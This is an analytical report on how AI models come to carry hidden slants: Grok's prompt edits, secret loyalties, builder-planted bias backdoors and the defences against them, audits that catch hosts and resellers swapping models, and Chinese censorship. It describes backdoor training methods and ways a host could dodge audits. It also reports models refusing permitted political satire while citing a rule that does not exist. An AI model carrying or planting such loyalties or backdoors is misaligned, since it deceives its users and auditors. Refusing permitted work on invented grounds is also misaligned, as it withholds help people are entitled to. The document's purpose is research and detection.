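Musk has openly slanted Grok. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user asking Grok about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, in line with his own views.

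The New York Times tested whether such fixes formed a pattern. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an article in The Decoder, reports that journalists used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from an opinion research centre, using system prompts that xAI had adopted at different dates. They asked, for example, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the May 2025 prompt, but named the left when given the early July prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers.

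By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData noted in *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Even the company's owner had only rough control over the result. The reporters also put the questions to a business version without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This suggests that most of the slant came from the prompt rather than the weights.

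Fortune (2025) also reported an expert's view that a prompt change by xAI explained Grok's rightward shift in early July. The change went through xAI's normal channels, and the company did not blame a rogue employee. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) reports that xAI attributed this to a code update that restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI treated the update as an error, though the instruction closely resembled one it had recently chosen on purpose.

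These cases suggest asking whether the person who changed a model had the authority to do so, and whether they concealed the change from colleagues and users. An engineer who secretly adds slanted examples acts as an insider, while a new political line announced by a chief executive is company policy. The hard case is a chief executive who privately orders a trusted engineer to add such examples, without telling the board, other staff or customers. It makes sense to treat that executive as an insider too, because the company's own checks failed.

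Outsiders can rarely tell which of these they are seeing. A company has an interest in blaming an unnamed employee for an embarrassing bias, because the claim protects its leaders and is almost impossible to disprove. But the explanation may be true, and no published evidence contradicts xAI's denial that Musk was involved in the February edit.

### Secret loyalties

So far, the hidden instruction or bias has affected only what a chatbot tells its users. An insider might instead want a model to help a particular person in whatever work it does. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues call this a secret loyalty in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A model has one if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, whom they call the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors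 or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an AI company executive or another powerful actor.

Their online summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. It also describes two ways in which secret loyalties vary. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation. The other is how wide a range of actions it covers, from one fixed output to whatever would best serve the principal in the situation. Veldra, the invented bicycle maker, can serve as the principal for the four extremes:

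| | One fixed action | Any action that helps Veldra |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only with a trigger** | Recommends a Veldra when a user asks about cycling in the rain | Looks for ways to help Veldra once a password appears |
| **Always active** | Adds praise of Veldra to every answer | Looks for ways to help Veldra in every task |

The top left cell is the backdoor that the contractor planted. Testers could find the loyalty in the bottom left cell within minutes. The loyalty in the bottom right cell could be much harder to recognise, because the model might do nothing unusual for weeks and then favour Veldra when it drafts a city's cycling policy. It also requires a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme persistently for an attacker without a trigger, and they judged that current models could not yet do this. They think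 such a loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in the model's abilities, since the attacker might use the same method for both.

Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4 as a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive questions. That word is rather strong, since one user's run of the same question produced no such search. On the public evidence, Grok 4 also does not meet two parts of the definition, because nobody has shown that xAI intended the behaviour, and Grok displayed its searches to anyone who opened the record of its reasoning. The summary uses the case more carefully, only to illustrate how an undisclosed loyalty might look, whether or not someone intended it.

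#### The case for concern

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it describes as a rough research note, Forethought expects secret loyalties to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successor could pass the loyalty on, and each later model could do the same. One insider's change could then remain after the insider left, and eventually affect every advanced model the company produced.

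Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, but they think executives warrant particular scrutiny. If a company's systems suddenly became much more powerful, its executives might face unprecedented temptation or pressure to use them for their own ends, under weaker constraints than ordinary employees. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. These cases show that executives sometimes deceive the public on a large scale, but not how often an AI executive would try to misuse the company's systems.

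Forethought also suspects that AI companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for an altered one. An insider who could do that would not need to poison training data. Like the edits to Grok's prompt, the swap would bypass the review of a deployed product, but users would have no edited prompt to read afterwards.

Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger make this case along with Kwon, but they are among Kwon's co-authors, so their agreement is not independent. None of them reports a confirmed secret loyalty in a deployed model.

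#### Why defenders may have the advantage

Unlike accidental failures of AI systems, secret loyalties must benefit someone. Kwon and colleagues call this weakness a "tractable defensive foothold". Testers can look for unexplained differences between how a model treats one head of government or chief executive and how it treats others in similar positions. The list of plausible principals is fairly short for the most dangerous loyalties, because few people could use a model that tried to seize power for them.

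The list is much longer for ordinary bias. It would have to include every party, brand and celebrity that might gain from a recommendation, and few testers would think to include Veldra.

Whoever installs a secret loyalty has to leave data, code or altered weights somewhere in the company's systems. They will probably want to test whether it worked, and a test that reveals the loyalty to them could also reveal it to a defender. If the company traces the loyalty to an employee, it can remove that employee, whereas an accidental flaw may return in the next training run. A loyalty planted at one company is also unlikely to be in a competitor's model, so large differences between the two models may help expose it. This comparison is less useful if one state has people inside several companies, or if one company's models have no close competitor.

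Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage if a company prevents swaps, audits its finished models and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data. In January 2026, it also thought that testers without access to a model's internals could probably detect a secret loyalty in the systems of that time. The available experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), found that small models trained to favour one politician were hard to identify from outside, but that checks of the training data found planted examples.

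Outside auditors therefore have reason to ask for the training data as well as the model. But the company holds the data, and an executive who can override its security controls may also decide what the auditors receive. For this reason, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that controls on access to training systems apply to executives as well as their staff.

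## Companies that build or serve the model

A company that decides to bias its own model does not have to get the biased dataset past its employees, as an insider would, so it has no need to disguise the examples or keep them few. It has to deceive users, auditors and regulators instead.

Companies that did not build the model can interfere too. A host runs another developer's open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. A reseller passes, or claims to pass, its customers' requests to another company's API.

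### The builder as adversary

Most experiments on backdoors in language models assume an outsider who can poison at most 5% of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2026) instead gives the adversary control of the whole fine-tuning process. The paper reports more than 1,000 evaluations of a scenario in which a builder fine-tunes an existing model and offers the result for download.

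The researchers worked mainly with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on three topics: abortion, Joe Biden and the company OpenAI. For each topic, they trained some versions to answer negatively and others positively. Biased examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by ten. The original Llama model scored 0.13 on every topic.

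Two of the five attacks, CBA and EmbedX, used word triggers, so the bias was meant to appear only when a question about the topic also contained chosen words such as "truck", "honestly" or "btw". CBA needs several trigger words at once, while EmbedX makes different words act as the same trigger inside the model.

The remaining three attacks used the topic itself as the trigger. In virtual prompt injection (VPI), the attacker instructed GPT-4 to write slanted answers, then trained the model on those answers without the instruction. Plain fine-tuning used slanted answers from Llama itself. Preference training showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded it for favouring the slanted one.

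If a topic triggers the bias, anyone who asks about that topic activates it, including testers. Using a specific word as the trigger hides the bias from most testers, but also from most users.

The researchers then tried two repairs on every attacked model, without using knowledge of the trigger. CROW trains the model further so that its internal signals change more evenly from one layer to the next, since triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. While the model is writing, CleanGen compares the probability of each word with the probability that a clean reference model gives it, and replaces suspicious words with the reference model's choice.

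The table shows results for negative bias, averaged over the three topics and four shares of biased data. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the untouched model scored 0.46.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
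| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

### Shares of biased data, and praise against criticism

With plain fine-tuning, the share of biased data had a large effect that the averages don't show. For questions about OpenAI, negativity was 0.15, 0.17 and 0.14 when biased examples made up 5%, 33% and 50% of the data, barely different from the untouched model. At 100%, it rose to 0.58. The larger Llama-2-13b-chat showed the same pattern, with 0.14 at 50% and 0.56 at 100%. A company that builds a model can replace the entire fine-tuning set at will, which an outsider could hardly ever do.

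VPI needed less control. Its score for OpenAI was 0.51 with 5% biased data and 0.49 with 100%. Das and colleagues suspect that it worked better because GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama 2, wrote its examples. An outsider can also use a capable model, so the builder's main advantage with this method is being certain that its examples enter the training data.

The highest single score, 0.61, came from preference training on Joe Biden with 5% biased data. That model's MMLU score fell to 0.21, worse than random guessing on four-option questions, so users would probably have noticed a problem. The other methods did little damage to general ability. Models trained with VPI kept the full 0.46, and those trained with plain fine-tuning scored about 0.43 or 0.44.

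Positive bias was much weaker. The most positive models scored 0.10, only 0.03 below the untouched one, and preference training often made the answers more negative. Das and colleagues suggest that the untouched model's answers about the topics were already favorable, which left little room to make them more positive. They also suggest that the model assigned the positive training texts a lower probability than the negative ones, which would make them harder to learn. These explanations seem somewhat at odds, since a model that already describes a topic favorably should assign praise a high probability.

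The scale may account for much of the difference because it measures negativity, and a neutral description and a gushing advertisement could both score 0. So the experiment is good evidence that a builder can train a model to write negatively about a topic, but weak evidence that training it to write praise is hard. For a company that wants to sell its own products, a better measure would be how often the model recommends them.

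All of these scores come from an automatic judge. Das and colleagues did not check them against human ratings, and they acknowledge that such judges have their own biases.

### Two repairs and their price

CROW removed most of the negative bias from plain fine-tuning and preference training. It failed against VPI, whose average score rose from 0.37 to 0.39. In a variant of VPI that put the slanted text after a normal answer, one model's negativity towards Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW was applied. CROW also reduced general ability in every case, and the drop was largest for the models where it had worked best.

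CleanGen reduced the success rates of all five attacks to roughly the untouched model's level, and MMLU scores stayed within 0.02 of the original. It requires more computation because the user has to keep two models in memory at once.

It also needs a clean reference model. The experiment had an ideal one, the untouched Llama from which the researchers had made the attacked versions. A user who has the original could run it instead, unless the builder's version can do something the original can't. Das and colleagues left such added abilities for later work. If a company trains a model from scratch and releases only the biased version, there is no clean original, and the user would have to rely on a different model with its own biases.

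### What an API customer can check

Users could attempt these repairs because they held the weights. CROW changes the weights, and CleanGen needs word probabilities and control over which words the model outputs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that most API customers get only text, or at best the probabilities of a few likely words. The table compares such a customer with someone who has downloaded the model.

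| Question | API customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Do the answers lean one way? | Can ask many questions and count | Can ask many questions and count |
| Does a hidden system prompt or filter cause it? | Usually cannot tell | Can run the model without either |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | Can compare only old and new answers | Can compare the files |
| Do testers and ordinary users get the same model? | Cannot be sure | Yes, if they run the same file |
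| Can the user correct a bias? | Can add instructions or filter the answers | Can also retrain the model |
| Did someone plant the bias deliberately? | Needs evidence from the company | Needs evidence from the company |

An API customer can still detect some changes in a model's bias. Testers of the Veldra chatbot could repeat their questions every month and keep the dated answers. If the bias rate rose suddenly, they would know that something had changed, but not what.

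A company that holds a model's weights may still be unable to find a backdoor in it. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. In some simple types of model, no efficient test can find it even with access to the weights and training data. Their proof covers classifiers with a secret trigger that the trainer adds to the input, so it does not apply to a chatbot that slants its answers whenever ordinary users mention a topic.

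### Hosts that serve another developer's model

Many customers use Meta's open-weight Llama models through a hosting company. The host could fine-tune the weights, add a hidden system prompt or serve a different model under the same name, and the customer would see only the text that comes back. But because the original weights are public, outsiders can compare the host's answers with those of a genuine copy.

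Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even two identical copies rarely give the same answer, and the test has to compare collections of answers. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a trusted copy. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character. Averages of these counts give a measure of difference:

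*D = agreement within the trusted copy's answers + agreement within the API's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets*

If both run the same model, D should be close to zero. The tester compares the trusted copy with itself many times to find out how large D can get by chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered by compressing the weights or adding a watermark to the text. Using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected these changes at a median rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 Llama services from nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's weights. Perplexity's services failed every test. Together AI, which the paper discloses was co-founded by its co-author Liang, had no failures.

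These failures are not evidence of planted bias. Hosts often compress a model to save money, and either compression or a wrongly implemented setting can change the answers. The test detects that two sources differ, but not in which direction or for what purpose.

In another experiment, more relevant to bias, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 1,000 samples. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the samples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If a host trained a political slant into a model, its answers about unrelated subjects might therefore reveal the change, although they did not test a slant.

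A host can make detection harder by altering only some of the answers. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a mixture in which q(x) is the probability that prompt x goes to the altered model:

*served model = (1 − q(x)) × genuine model + q(x) × altered model*

Since q can depend on the prompt, a host could set it to 1 for questions about a certain election and 0 for everything else. Testers would then find nothing unless they asked about the election, no matter how many Wikipedia prompts they sent.

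A host might also recognise a tester's unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and send each one to the API only once. They use the trusted copy to calculate how predictable the words in the API's answer are, then rank that score among the scores of many answers from the copy. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. They report that, with the same number of requests, their test was better than Gao's at detecting compressed weights, hidden system prompts, fine-tuning and complete replacement of the model.

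Newer work suggests that both tests are less useful when honest hosts differ in their settings. Some hosts make the model's word choices more random or penalise repetition, usually without announcing it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that when all the tests had to tolerate 16 to 19 ordinary settings, neither earlier test detected a host that used a substitute for 10% of 200 requests. The company's own test caught the study's main substitutes in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and the type of request, and wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. With one older version of the same model, it detected nothing in one of the two request types.

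This is the company's own comparison, and all the substitutes were different models that a host might use to save money. *API-TAIL* counts answers to which the genuine model would assign a very low probability. A copy lightly retrained on one topic might produce few of those, so the results probably overstate how well the test would detect a planted bias.

### Resellers of closed models

A closed model has no public weights to compare with, but a tester can compare a reseller with the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which attract customers who can't get the official service in their country or find it too expensive. They identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and examined three closely.

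Researchers sent carefully chosen questions to 24 of the models that resellers offered and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven failed to match the model the reseller had named. Two services sold as GPT-5 produced answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from a Chinese developer. If that match is correct, customers unknowingly received the other developer's political leanings without anyone having to train a new bias into a model.

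Such a match is not proof, because the tests make errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was running. Their question-based method missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the services that used the claimed model. Gao's test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%. A pass also applies only to the time of the test, because the reseller can change models the next day.

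*KBF* (2026) reports a better result from another method that compares a reseller with the official API. The method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with no substitution. Because there were only 16 such comparisons, the true false alarm rate could still be well above zero.

All of these methods use the developer's version as the standard. If a developer trains a bias into its own model, an honest host will reproduce the bias and pass every test. To detect it, a customer has to compare the developer's model with other models or with an older version, and then decide which differences are suspicious.

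### An answer cut off at the API

A provider can also change what users learn without altering the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as email and web search. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5 through the API of Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer.

A researcher asked Quinn about a news report that a Hong Kong court had sentenced the media owner Jimmy Lai to 20 years in prison. Quinn searched the web and drafted a list of points, including the charges and the international condemnation. Then the reply stopped mid-sentence with the message "An unknown error occurred". Replies to questions about research into censorship in Chinese models failed in the same way.

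The model had already generated much of the relevant information, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the missing answer. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruption to the API, which is plausible. But one reply broke off just after a sentence in Chinese that declined to answer, and that sentence might have come from a filter or from the model's training. Kimi's weights are public, but the case study doesn't include a test on a downloaded copy, which might distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show whether Moonshot acted by choice or under legal orders.

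An interruption like this leaves a visible gap, which a user may take for a technical fault. Quinn's user asked for help with debugging. A slanted answer would have been harder to notice because it would have looked complete.

### Motives and the cost of exposure

The best-documented reason for altering a service is to save money. A host or reseller that charges for an expensive model but runs a cheaper one profits on every request, whether or not the answers influence anyone. Some operators also have little reputation to lose. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, and four services have since closed. A mismatch between the model sold and the model run does not establish that the operator intended to deceive anyone.

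None of these studies documents a company that secretly trained its model to favour a product, party or person. In their experiment, Das and colleagues make the reasonable assumption that the builder has ideological aims. Musk's promises to change Grok show that an owner may want a chatbot to share his politics, but he made them publicly.

How a company would weigh the gains against the risk is largely conjecture. A developer that sells to businesses could lose many customers if they learned that its model secretly favoured its owner's other products. A small bias would be harder to prove, but it would bring in less per answer, and nothing unless users acted on what they read. An owner with a political aim might accept a financial loss. The owner might also announce the slant, which would attract users who agree with it and leave nothing to expose. Concealment is more useful for paid recommendations,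 which lose much of their influence once users know about the payment.

Once a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and study it years later with better methods. A company that offers only an API can replace the model after the first complaint, leaving investigators with saved answers and whatever records they can obtain. This gives a dishonest company a reason to keep its weights private. Many honest companies do the same to protect their investment, so secrecy itself is not evidence of bias.

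## Governments that instruct providers

A company may also bias its model because the law requires it. China requires this of every company that offers a chatbot to the public there. The state can set the standard, check the product and leave the training to the company, so it doesn't need access to the data or the weights.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. They must also prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. Other bans, on subjects such as terrorism and obscenity, resemble many Western companies' own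 policies.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces these duties to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and to 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter what they carry. Filtering suits posts that already exist, but a language model's text is unpredictable, as ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* notes. The Interim Measures therefore extend to training. A provider that discovers forbidden output must stop it and correct the model, for example by training it further.

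In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned the general duties into numbers:

- A provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.
- The provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable.
- It must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it samples.
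- It must keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it samples.

The last rule prevents a company from avoiding risk by having its model refuse every political question. The model has to answer some of them acceptably, which gives the company a reason to train it to express a particular point of view as well as to refuse.

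In China, a provider must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before opening a service that could influence public opinion. Providers' political duties have stayed in place through three rule changes. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, a national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 but kept its general approach, and amendments that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

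The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that offer their models only elsewhere, so they do not require a company to give users abroad a biased model. But training a separate model for those users costs money, and a company that publishes the weights of its domestic model also gives them any bias it trained into that model.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) compared Chinese and non-Chinese models in six categories. Refusal rates differed significantly in every category except discrimination. The non-Chinese models still scored 88.6% for compliance on plain questions, although they had not been trained for the Chinese market. Developers elsewhere apparently also want much of the behaviour the benchmark checks, so a high compliance score is poor evidence of political bias.

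### Measurements of Chinese models

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, political scientists Pan and Xu wrote 145 political questions in June 2023 and asked models from China and elsewhere to answer them. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were simply worse.

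The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

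The percentages behind that ratio are small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched the party's talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because the questions changed, these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones and are not evidence that Chinese models became more biased. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results for ability and cost but none for censorship.

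The centre has a stake in the results. Its tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The score also counts only Chinese official narratives, so a model that repeated US official narratives would do well. The direction of the results is still credible, because academic audits that used other questions and methods found the same direction.

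*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* adopts a distinction between "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, and "soft" censorship, an evasive answer. Soft censorship is harder to count. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) checks answers against more than 1,500 established facts, which can reveal omissions as well as false statements. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept 100 that drew the least accurate answers. They used 10 to develop their methods and 90 for the test. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and MiniMax refused some questions, and in other answers they omitted key facts or got them wrong. Because the researchers selected the worst cases, the test doesn't measure how often users get such answers.

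Counting refusals may also become less informative. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared how Chinese and other models answer questions about sensitive and ordinary pictures. As its title indicates, it describes a shift from refusing to answer towards answering in the state's terms.

### Telling trained bias from a filter

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of American and Chinese models, draws no conclusions about the weights alone, because providers may add hidden instructions or filters. If a model is open-weight, researchers can ask a downloaded copy and the official service the same questions. Any restriction that remains in the downloaded copy is in the weights, while the provider probably added those that appear only on the service.

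DeepSeek's service has a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin through the company's API. Some requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

But the censorship is also in R1's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the model outside DeepSeek's service. (Ali Naseh also led the Stable Diffusion study, and US government agencies helped fund *R1dacted*.) They collected questions from Twitter, Reddit and a language model, and discarded any that three American models classified as harmful. They kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored in English, so its censorship rate on this set is necessarily 100%.

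In a second, more informative test, the researchers put 30 new questions to R1 in each of 96 sensitive categories. It censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories. The lowest censorship rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases, it skipped this step and gave a stock reply favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. In the remaining cases, it refused to answer. It showed no sign of censorship when asked to summarise or translate sensitive articles, which suggests that it was trained to censor direct questions specifically.

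Other models censored far fewer of the same 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them when it ran on Microsoft's cloud. The downloaded version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 questions, but the model was significantly stricter on Alibaba's own website. It seems that Alibaba relied mainly on restrictions in its online service, while DeepSeek also trained them into the model. Both approaches can satisfy a regulator who tests the finished product.

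Naseh and colleagues conclude that design choices during training or alignment probably caused R1's behaviour. The stock replies make this plausible. State media in web training data would hardly explain why a model stops reasoning before it repeats official views, though it might also learn the views themselves that way.

They also tested how much data such a restriction requires. They added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and its mathematics and science scores did not consistently fall. With ten identical refusals instead, it censored 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics, much as the bias in Stable Diffusion appeared in response to prompts with only one of the trigger words.

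### Training the bias out again

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove the restriction from R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and released the result in 2025 as R1 1776.

This worked in the sense that, when Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776, it refused none and gave no stock replies. They then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, which they had induced to answer. Two OpenAI models judged accuracy, and GPT-4.1 rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. GPT-4.1 marked as false R1 1776's claim that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

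This comparison calls for some caution because the judges were models, they chose between two answers without counting the errors in each, and the researchers were comparing a rival product with their own method. Still, the result suggests that a model can stop refusing without becoming more reliable.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove what it calls information guidance, the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering opinion through the choice and framing of content. The two findings may be compatible, because Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock replies, and an answer can contain neither and still present events the way Beijing would.

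Perplexity also had to decide what counted as a good answer to each of 40,000 prompts. It used the same method as a company that trains a bias in, and users have to trust its judgement on those 300 topics instead of DeepSeek's.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has put political conditions on the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

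In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The order lets companies comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and asks agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its system's removal.

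As written, the neutrality principle comes close to banning covert bias injection, since it permits a slant that users can see. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma that distorts models, and includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in it. A developer who wants government business can easily infer which answers will cause trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that companies would abandon work that makes models less discriminatory and more accurate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, defended the order, saying it does not tell companies which outputs they must or must not produce.

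The American order is mildly worded and puts pressure on companies through federal contracts. A company can ignore the order, give up those contracts and sell the same model to everyone else. In China, a company that fails its assessment cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public. The Chinese rules also require support for the state's values, whereas the American order requires neutrality and lets officials decide what counts as neutral.

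The order's reach is uncertain. It states that it does not regulate private AI in general, but a company that retrains its main model to satisfy federal buyers would also change the answers its other customers get. The company could avoid this by giving agencies a separate system prompt.

### American models and governments that punish criticism

Speech laws may influence models even at companies not subject to them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models, eight of them American, in March 2026. The Board reviews content decisions at Meta, which funds it through an independent trust and made one of the tested models.

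The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). They asked the models in English, from an Australian internet address, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second, but refusal rates differed greatly between models.

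| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two Chinese models were no more reluctant than some American ones. They differed when the researchers asked for opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's clear answers about China's authorities were favourable. R1 favoured them in 84% of its answers, but Turkey's in only 2%. Both models ran on Google's cloud with its optional filters switched off, so DeepSeek's own service cannot explain this.

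The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. Companies may have restricted them deliberately, the refusals may have come from associations in the training data, or several causes may have combined. The reasons the models gave are of little help. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused to write flyers about Xi Jinping, citing a supposed rule against criticising any political leader, but wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

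Concern for the user's safety might explain part of the difference. Among answers advising against protest, 57% mentioned risk when the place was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. Someone in Bangkok could go to prison for a flyer about the king, so a model that does not know where the user is might advise caution, even though that advice is useless to a protester in Brisbane.

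Speech laws alone also don't explain the refusals about Taiwan well. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, or controversial subjects in general. The sample includes only ten places, so one such exception matters.

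*AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (Associated Press, 2026) describes separate research on state-influenced text in training data. That research found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. Until someone documents a government instruction to the companies, the American models' refusals are better described as bias of unknown origin than as injected bias.

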